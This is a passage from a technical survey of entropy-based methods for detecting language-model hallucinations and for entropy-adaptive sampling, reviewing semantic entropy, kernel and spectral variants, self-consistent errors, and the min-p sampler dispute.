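The grouping can also fail. In one *Nature* example, Llama 2 70B Chat answered a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year and others gave the full date. The algorithm put these in separate groups and flagged the question, although all the answers were compatible and the model's main answer was right.

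### Checking the claims in a biography

A paragraph makes many claims, so two versions of it rarely mean exactly the same thing. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model may write about a person's family in one version and about their profession in the next. The versions then differ in meaning even if the model can state all the facts correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues instead split each text into separate claims and checked them one by one. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The procedure had four steps:

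1. A language model broke each biography into factual claims, 150 in total.
2. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.

They also loosened the test for equivalence, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as equivalent. If more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers treated the entropy as maximal.

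The researchers labelled the claims by hand and found 45 of the 150 false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than P(True) and better than directly asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave the highest accuracy on the remaining claims when the system rejected up to about 20% of the total. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly more accurate. The test was small and used only one model to write the biographies. The main source of error was the second step, because some of the generated questions missed the point of the claim.

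The procedure is also expensive. Checking the 150 claims took 2,700 short answers, in addition to the calls for writing questions and testing entailment.

### Reading semantic entropy from hidden states

Measuring semantic entropy for a question takes about five to ten times as much computation as answering it, because the model has to generate extra samples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid those samples by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token.

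To train a probe, they gave a model many questions, saved its hidden state for each one, and computed the discrete semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the group from the hidden state. Training needs no correct answers, because the labels come from how much the model's sampled answers disagree. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model and can predict the group before the model writes the first word of its answer.

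The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 for short answers. The highest values, on BioASQ, are weaker evidence because that dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. A separate test suggests that the probes also detect real changes in uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

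Predicting high entropy is easier than detecting false answers. To test how well their semantic entropy probes detected false answers, Kossen and colleagues compared them with similar probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, the semantic entropy probes scored an average of 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers (one point is 0.01). But they did worse than semantic entropy itself, and even worse than naive entropy computed from ten samples. Their advantage is that they add almost no computation, though they require access to hidden states, which companies' APIs usually don't provide.

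### Getting more information from fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) still samples answers but uses each sample more efficiently. With only two samples, the discrete formula gives either 0 nats if the answers agree or 0.69 if they don't, so it treats every question with two matching answers as completely certain.

Their Bayesian estimator starts with a belief about how probable each possible meaning is and updates it after every sample. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. If there are $K$ possible meanings, $c_j$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the initial belief, the expected entropy is

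$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(N + K\alpha + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{c_j + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}\,\psi(c_j + \alpha + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With three possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two matching answers give an estimate of 0.78 nats and ten matching answers give 0.47. The discrete formula gives zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of certainty.

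The estimator then uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning's probability must be at least the total probability of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the other two meanings share at most 0.05, so the entropy can't exceed 0.23 nats. The estimator can therefore be useful after a single sample, when there is no other answer to compare it with.

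The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues average over plausible values. They used 200 training questions for each combination of model and dataset to estimate how common each value was. The method stops sampling answers to a question once the variance of its entropy estimate is low enough, which leaves more samples for harder questions.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on four datasets with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral Small (24B). They followed the *Nature* procedure after fixing bugs in the code that generated its data. On average, their method needed 41% fewer samples than the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC, but it requires token probabilities and a set of training questions.

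The Bayesian estimator's advantage over the discrete formula is largest when samples are scarce. With two samples for every question, the Bayesian estimator averaged 0.749 over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the discrete formula averaged 0.677. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. The Bayesian estimator did not always beat simpler scores with two samples. For Mistral Small on SQuAD, it reached 0.667, while the log-probability of a single answer reached 0.698.

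### Treating similarity of meaning as a matter of degree

The methods above all place two answers either in the same group or in different groups. Nikitin and colleagues point out that this treats "granny smith" and "house" as equally different from "apple". Their Kernel Language Entropy replaces the groups with a table of similarities between answers, called a kernel.

A program scores each pair of answers for entailment in both directions, counting 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The sum of the two scores, between 0 and 2, becomes the strength of the link between the answers in a graph. The heat kernel turns this graph into a matrix of similarities that also reflect indirect links through other answers. After scaling, the eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so their Shannon entropy can serve as the uncertainty score. Physicists call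 this quantity von Neumann entropy.

With two sampled answers whose similarity is $s$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & s/2 \\ s/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 \pm s}{2}$$

If the answers contradict each other, their similarity $s$ is 0 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two separate groups. At one plausible setting of the heat kernel ($t = 0.5$), two answers that are neutral towards each other have a similarity of 0.46 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. Two that entail each other have a similarity of 0.76 and an entropy of 0.37 nats. Even paraphrases therefore have nonzero entropy at this setting, but this doesn't matter if the score is only used to rank questions.

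Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly for any grouping. The kernel method is therefore more general, but whether it detects errors better depends on the kernel chosen. In their tests on five datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B Instruct.

Part of the larger gain may come from a weak baseline. The *Nature* study reported 0.78 to 0.81 for semantic entropy across its models, including the same Llama model on the same five datasets. It grouped answers with GPT-3.5, whereas Nikitin and colleagues used the smaller DeBERTa. They also used a different model to grade the answers, so the comparison is not exact. But a better entailment model might provide much of the gain that the kernel does.

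Another approach uses the graph's eigenvalues to count groups softly. Li and colleagues, whose method of combining several scores appeared earlier, tested a spectral score of this kind:

$$\text{EigV} = \sum_i \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the answers are linked. If the answers form three separate groups, with full similarity inside each, the score is exactly 3. In this ideal case the score, unlike semantic entropy, does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so a split of seven, two and one scores the same as a split of four, three and three. Weaker or overlapping links give values between whole numbers.

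Li and colleagues found that this score beat semantic entropy by 1.1 to 4.4 points of AUROC across four models and two datasets. However, they labelled a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference, so a model that answered a question correctly 60% of the time counted as hallucinating on it. These labels partly measure consistency, which probably helps explain why the AUROCs for semantic entropy were as high as 0.95.

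Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking, with the eigenvalue score 0.8 to 2.6 points below semantic entropy on average. Their own method, Rényi spectral uncertainty, makes two changes to earlier kernel methods. It lets each answer belong partly to several groups, based on a combination of entailment and the similarity of numerical representations of the text. It also replaces Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy, whose order $\alpha$ controls how much rare meanings count:

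$$U_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i \lambda_i^\alpha$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ come from a kernel built from the soft groups. Li and Du use $\alpha = 2$, which gives less weight to small eigenvalues than Shannon entropy does, so a single odd answer affects the score less. For eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.62 nats, while the Shannon entropy is 0.80 nats.

The experiments tested the method on four datasets with four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROCs for the method and three of the nine others it was compared with. The degree score is a simple measure based on how similar each answer is to the others.

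| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Degree score | Rényi spectral uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

Rényi spectral uncertainty had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were small. On average, it scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than semantic entropy and only 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the best other method for each model. The degree score did almost as well without using soft groups or Rényi entropy.

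Even this lead may be slightly inflated, because Li and Du chose $\alpha$ by comparing six values on the same four datasets, using Llama-3.2-1B. With $\alpha$ close to 1, where the measure is nearly Shannon entropy, the average for that model was 0.796, lower than for ordinary semantic entropy. A fixed order of 2 might work just as well on new questions, but this experiment can't confirm it.

Sampling more than ten answers did not help much either. With Llama-3.2-1B, the average AUROC of Li and Du's method rose from 0.729 with three answers to 0.809 with ten, then stayed at 0.809 with fifty. Sampling noise therefore seems to cause few of the remaining mistakes.

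## Which false answers do entropy measures miss?

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong year, 1871, each time. All ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 10/10, so the discrete semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1, or zero. The entropy would also be zero if 1871 were the right year.

Every score that uses only the model's output distribution has this limit, because the distribution is the same whether or not the answer is true. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues on similar grounds that most uncertainty methods for language models measure how consistent the answers are with each other, not whether they are correct. Entropy helps find errors only because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones.

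Ten sampled answers can all match even when the model assigns some probability to other answers. An answer with a probability of 0.9, for example, will appear in all ten samples about 35% of the time. Token probabilities may then show some uncertainty that counting the answers misses.

### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected repeated errors from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested detectors on sets where every wrong answer was self-consistent and on sets where every wrong answer was one that varied. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models and datasets.

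| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy collapses as a detector here largely because of how the errors were selected. Errors chosen for their agreement have an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The other detectors don't measure agreement between samples, so their losses are more informative. The probe kept the most signal, which suggests that hidden states contain some evidence of error that the answers don't show.

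Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling would therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain in bigger models. Some of the self-consistent errors might vary at temperature 1, which the *Nature* study of semantic entropy used.

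### Wrong under one prompt, right under another

A model can repeat a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put each question after a short, harmless story. In one story, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob take a test.

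The researchers measured how certain each model was of answers that had become wrong. Depending on the model and the measure, 10% to 40% of these answers counted as certain, using the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of its threshold, so this result alone doesn't establish a distinct kind of error.

The overlap between the two stories is better evidence. With semantic entropy as the measure, 7–27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error in either story did so in both, compared with 3–11% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. High-certainty errors therefore seem to depend partly on the question.

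Resampling can't expose such an error if every sample uses the same misleading prompt, but changing the prompt might. For at least half of the questions that a model got wrong in either story, it made the error in only one of them, so comparing answers across differently worded prompts should reveal many of these errors.

### False claims that follow earlier ones

In a long response, one false claim can lead to others because the model continues from its own text, which researchers call snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this in Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies, answers to general factual prompts, and descriptions of subjects from real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's Claude split the responses into claims and checked each against web searches or, for the chatbot subjects, a fixed collection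 of pages. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels.

Chakrabarti compares each model with a larger one. For a possible next token $x$, the disagreement between the model $M$ and the larger model $O$ is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

Averaged over the smaller model's distribution, its square splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

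The KL divergence is the average disagreement, and the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much the disagreement differs between tokens. Computing this variance requires the larger model as well as the smaller one. When four Qwen3 models began their first unsupported claim, token entropy and both measures of disagreement rose together. The rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the rise in the standard deviation of $\delta$ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Token entropy can therefore look normal again while the two models' predictions still differ.

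To test whether semantic entropy also misses later claims, Chakrabarti drew 25 responses to each prompt. For every unsupported claim, a DeBERTa model judged whether each response entailed the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. Each claim's score is the entropy over these three labels, so it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

| Model | First unsupported claim in a run | Unsupported claims that directly follow |
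|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 nats | 0.264 nats |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 nats | 0.204 nats |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 nats | 0.203 nats |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 nats | 0.167 nats |

Entropy was 28–34% lower on the follow-on claims, which were also more common (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti concludes that the detector cannot detect them, but the test compares unsupported claims only with each other. Entropy would still separate the follow-on errors from supported claims fairly well if supported claims average 0.05 nats, but not if they average 0.20.

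Entropy may also be low simply because the other responses don't address the claim. Suppose a response says that a chemist studied in Vienna and then names her supervisor there. Other responses may name other cities, which contradicts the first claim, but few will mention a supervisor. If all 25 are neutral towards the second claim, its entropy is zero, however unsure the model was of the name. The 25 responses also start from the original prompt rather than continuing from the first false claim, so they don't measure how certain the model became after making that claim.

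### Do larger models snowball faster?

Larger models were more reliable overall in Chakrabarti's paper, although its title suggests the opposite. The share of supported claims rose from 37% for Qwen3-0.6B to 75% for Qwen3-32B on the general factual prompts, and from 9% to 65% on the biographies.

"Degradation" grew with model size. It is the rise in the rate of unsupported claims between the start and end of a response, divided by the rate at the start. On the general prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model went from 63% to about 72%, a degradation of 14%, and the largest went from 11% to about 28%, a degradation of 153%. The largest model made unsupported claims far less often at both points, and its degradation is high partly because its starting rate was low.

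In percentage points, the rise on these prompts was about 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. But on the other two benchmarks, the largest Qwen3 model had the biggest rise, at about 32 and 40 points. Percentage points can also mislead, because the error rate of a model that starts out wrong on 97% of claims can rise by at most 3 points.

Snowballing can be measured directly by comparing how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. In responses that contained both kinds, Qwen3-0.6B made an unsupported claim 80% of the time after an unsupported one and 74% of the time after a supported one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio between the two rates was 1.08 for the smaller model and 1.71 for the larger, so an unsupported claim predicts another more strongly in the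 larger model, even though that model makes them less often in both cases. Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject.

### Can raw scores reveal what probabilities hide?

The softmax function discards the overall level of the raw scores. Scores of 10, 8 and 7 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 0. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use this level to tell apart questions on which all the sampled answers agree. Their method groups $n$ answers by meaning and gives group $C_k$ the score

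$$U(C_k) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the raw score of its token at position $t$. A lower value indicates a more reliable answer. If five matching answers have an average raw score of 20, their energy is −20. If five matching answers to another question average 12, their energy is −12. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions.

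Ma and colleagues cite earlier work on neural networks that found higher raw scores for inputs resembling the training data. High scores on a question could therefore mean that the model had plenty of training on similar questions. But the log loss depends only on probabilities, which don't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so training leaves the raw scores partly unconstrained. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the useful signal to side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network. The signal could therefore differ between models.

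They tested the method on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Wrong answers when all agree | Semantic Energy when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44% | 0.667 |
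| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14% | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy recovers some signal where semantic entropy has none, but the signal is weak, and how much of it comes from the level of the raw scores is unclear. A token's raw score equals its log-probability plus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so Semantic Energy includes surprisal. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy. Comparing it with the average log-probability of the same answers would show whether the raw scores add any signal.

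### Questions with several answers or several readings

High entropy can also cause false alarms when a question has several right answers, like the request for a French city.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any of several right answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much accuracy improves when a system rejects the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking.

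Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. The score for mean token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405. The score for the model's own stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262, although this varied a lot between models.

The questions with a missing detail had the opposite effect. Models almost never asked for clarification and often settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. When the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444. Ambiguous questions can therefore cause entropy measures to miss errors rather than raise false alarms.

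Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that performance fell more steeply, to nearly random, on ambiguous questions for which they had the true distribution of answers. On such questions, a model that ignores one of two equally valid answers has lower entropy than a model that gives both equal probability.

One response is to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating it from the plausible readings of a question before the model answers, because answers also depend on what the model knows. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal to uncertainty scores helps predict errors. Its models need training questions labeled for ambiguity, which may not exist for every subject.

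### Mistakes in grouping and grading

Some apparent failures of entropy measures come from errors in the programs that group and grade the answers. If an entailment model wrongly puts one of ten equivalent answers in a separate group, the discrete semantic entropy rises from zero to 0.33 nats. If it wrongly merges a group of seven answers with a group of three, the entropy falls from 0.61 nats to zero even though the answers disagree.

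Such mistakes are more likely in mathematics. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) points out that two solutions can look equivalent because they share most of their steps, yet end in different answers. Two very different derivations can also reach the same answer. The paper's consistency and entailment detectors did well on biographies. On GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition problems, they found errors but struggled to recognise correct solutions. Since 861 of the solutions contained errors, a detector that flagged every solution would have been right 86% of the time.

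Grading mistakes can make high-certainty errors look more common than they are. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the grader rejects 5% of the right answers because of their wording, the count of consistent errors rises from 100 to 145, and nearly a third of those are not errors. Simhi and colleagues found that exact word matching was unreliable in this way and removed 10% to 45% of the answers it had marked wrong. They accepted losing some real errors because they only wanted to show that high-certainty errors exist.

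### What can complement entropy?

Combining several scores makes detection steadier, but it doesn't help with repeated errors if every score measures disagreement. Li and colleagues' multiple-testing method converts four disagreement scores to p-values and combines them. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the basic rule flags a question if the smallest p-value is at most 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036 or the largest at most 0.048. In their experiments, they scaled these limits together to match the 10% rate.

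At that rate, the combination detected 82–91% of the questions labelled as hallucinations on TriviaQA, compared with 76–87% for semantic entropy alone. On CoQA, it detected 57–71%, compared with 51–57%. The best single score did slightly better than the combination on CoQA for every model, but the best score differed between models. Combining scores mainly protects against choosing a bad one, such as lexical similarity, which detected only 30% in one TriviaQA test.

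If all 20 sampled answers are identical, all four scores are at their lowest possible values. Every calibration question then scores at least as high, so each p-value is 1 and the method can't flag the answer.

A second model can supply the missing information because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. They fed one model's answer to another, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two models' probe scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC on unfamiliar datasets from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

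The second model was always larger in these tests, so part of the gain may reflect its greater knowledge. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter version raised it to 0.879. The method requires labelled answers for training and access to both models' hidden states.

A larger model can also adjust a smaller model's next-token probabilities during writing. Chakrabarti did this at points where the two models strongly disagreed, reducing the variance of $\delta$ while keeping its mean fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74%, using the best setting for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The larger model has to run alongside the smaller one, so in many cases it would be simpler to have the larger model write the response.

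Retrieval compares an answer with outside documents, so it can catch an error that the model repeats every time. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) contrasts retrieval with self-consistency methods, which fail when a model is overconfident. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment, giving Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer tripled its accuracy on TriviaQA. In practice, a system has to find the passage itself and may retrieve one that is irrelevant or wrong.

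## How can entropy steer the way a model writes and reasons?

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. It can get stuck in a loop because once a phrase has appeared, it is often more likely to appear again. Sampling from the whole distribution can produce nonsense. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, the chance of picking at least one over 1,000 tokens is about 63%, and the model then has to continue from it.

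Samplers usually remove unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, so with k = 50 it keeps 50 tokens even where only one makes sense. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, top-p sampling at p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens and rescales them to 0.78 and 0.22. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at each position, so a sampler can use it to adjust the cutoff for each token.

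### Setting the temperature token by token

An early rule of this kind comes from Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, short for entropy-based dynamic temperature. It computes the token entropy $H$ first and then sets the temperature for that position:

$$T = T_0 \cdot 0.8^{\theta / H}$$

$T_0$ is the highest temperature allowed, and $\theta$ controls how quickly the temperature drops as the model becomes more certain. The paper suggests starting with $T_0 = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0.1$. At a position with an entropy of 0.01 nats, the temperature is 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.06. At 1.5 nats, it is 0.59. The reasoning is that a confident model should stick to its choice, while an uncertain one can explore. (Wang, Yu and colleagues later tested raising the temperature only at high-entropy tokens.)

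With these settings, the rule has little effect when entropy is very low or high. At 0.01 nats, the most likely token already has about 99.9% of the probability, and at 1.5 nats, the temperature is nearly the same as a fixed 0.6. The effect is larger in between, and at 0.1 nats, for example, the temperature is 0.48.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with versions of Llama-2-13B fine-tuned for summarisation, translation and two question-answering tasks. Their main score measures the distance from an ideal combination of quality and diversity, so lower is better. Compared with fixed temperatures, the rule lowered the score from 12.19 to 11.61 on summarisation and by 0.13 and 0.29 on two other tasks, but raised it slightly on the fourth. The rule also beat fixed temperatures on all four tasks when measured by a second score, which was rescaled to the range of results in the experiment.

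High entropy is also not always a reason to sample more randomly. Extra randomness is harmless when a model is choosing among French cities, but it can make the model less likely to give a composer's correct birth year. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a small network that uses the model's hidden state to set a temperature, either for each token or for the whole answer. To train it, they sampled several responses at different temperatures, scored them, and made the temperatures behind the best response more likely than those behind the worst. The network learned to use low temperatures for mathematics and higher ones for stories. It did better than any fixed temperature on a mix of tasks, which suggests that the right amount of randomness depends on the user's request as well as on entropy.

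### Cutoffs that adapt to the distribution

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.2 and token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the cutoff is 0.14, so min-p removes the third token. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.05, the cutoff would be 0.01, and many more tokens could stay.

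Min-p uses only the top probability. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, use the whole distribution and need no fraction to tune. Their cutoff is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$L = \sum_j p_j^2$$

The cutoff $L$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $L$ is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so only the first token is kept. For four cities with a probability of 0.25 each, $L$ is 0.25, and all four are kept. The cutoff cannot exceed the highest probability, so at least one token always remains. The negative logarithm of $L$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which Li and Du applied to sampled answers. The cutoff therefore falls as this entropy rises.

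The rule can be strict. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the cutoff is 0.42, so the sampler drops even the token with probability 0.4. The paper also offers a relaxed version for users who want more diversity, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would lower a cutoff of 0.54 by only about 0.000003.

Tan, Wu and Howard tested three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions and on story writing, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. They report that p-less sampling stayed accurate as the temperature rose, while other samplers often got worse, and that people preferred the stories it produced. Some of this stability probably comes from the strict cutoff, because p-less sampling is the same as greedy decoding when only one token passes. In the three-token example, this still happens at temperature 2, where the probabilities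 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 and the cutoff is 0.39.

Stability at high temperatures also matters only to people who want to use high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes a cutoff based on raw scores instead. With top-p and min-p, a program can avoid part of the problem by removing tokens before applying the temperature. For a user who can choose the temperature, the useful comparison is between samplers each running at its own best temperature.

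### The dispute over min-p sampling

The ICLR 2025 version of *Turning Up the Heat*, which the machine-learning conference selected for a talk, reported that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support this claim.

In the original human study, people rated texts from three samplers, but the paper left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing min-p with the two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, which used longer stories and different settings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues,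 min-p led there mainly in settings where all the samplers scored worse than they did in other settings.

Another weakness of the original comparison that used a language model as a judge is that min-p got about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling. More tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose all the samplers and settings are equally good, and each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten settings will then score about 1.5 points above the true value on average, while a single setting will have no such advantage.

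To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tried 31 temperatures and, for samplers with an extra setting, six values of that setting. They then drew random sets of settings, of the same size for each sampler, and compared the best scores. Min-p generally matched the other samplers or did slightly worse. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two of 12 models.

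This result covers only one benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that new evidence could change their conclusion. They also accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, where all samplers perform worse. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) recalls a student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that selective reporting could make any sampler look best. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the sweep's results. Small gains for any new sampler deserve caution unless the samplers it was compared with were tuned as much.

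### Why entropy drifts in long outputs

The samplers above work on one position at a time, so they can miss entropy miscalibration, a problem that builds up over a long text. It is the growing gap that Cao and colleagues measured between a model's output entropy and its log loss on human text.

Cao and colleagues explain the growth with a simple theoretical model. A language model sees $m$ tokens in training, and it derails after writing any token that it saw only once. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to

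$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For the code studied, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would make derailing ten times rarer. For stories, $\alpha$ was about 1.1 and the exponent about −0.10, so the same improvement would take roughly ten billion times as much data. Ordinary text contains so many rare words and facts that more training data always brings in new ones.

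Measurements on real models broadly agreed with the theory. In the two newer model families, the calibration error fell as model size increased, with an exponent of about −0.13 on text and −0.35 on code. A tenfold larger model would therefore have about 26% less error on text and 55% less on code. The theory was tested on only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed to confirm the link.

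Good next-token prediction does not rule out a large drift in entropy. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* proved an upper limit on this drift, but the limit is too loose to help with long texts. For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and an average error of 0.001 nats per token, it is about 16,900 nats, which is more than the highest entropy possible for such a text, about 11,900 nats.

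### Choosing tokens by the entropy of what follows

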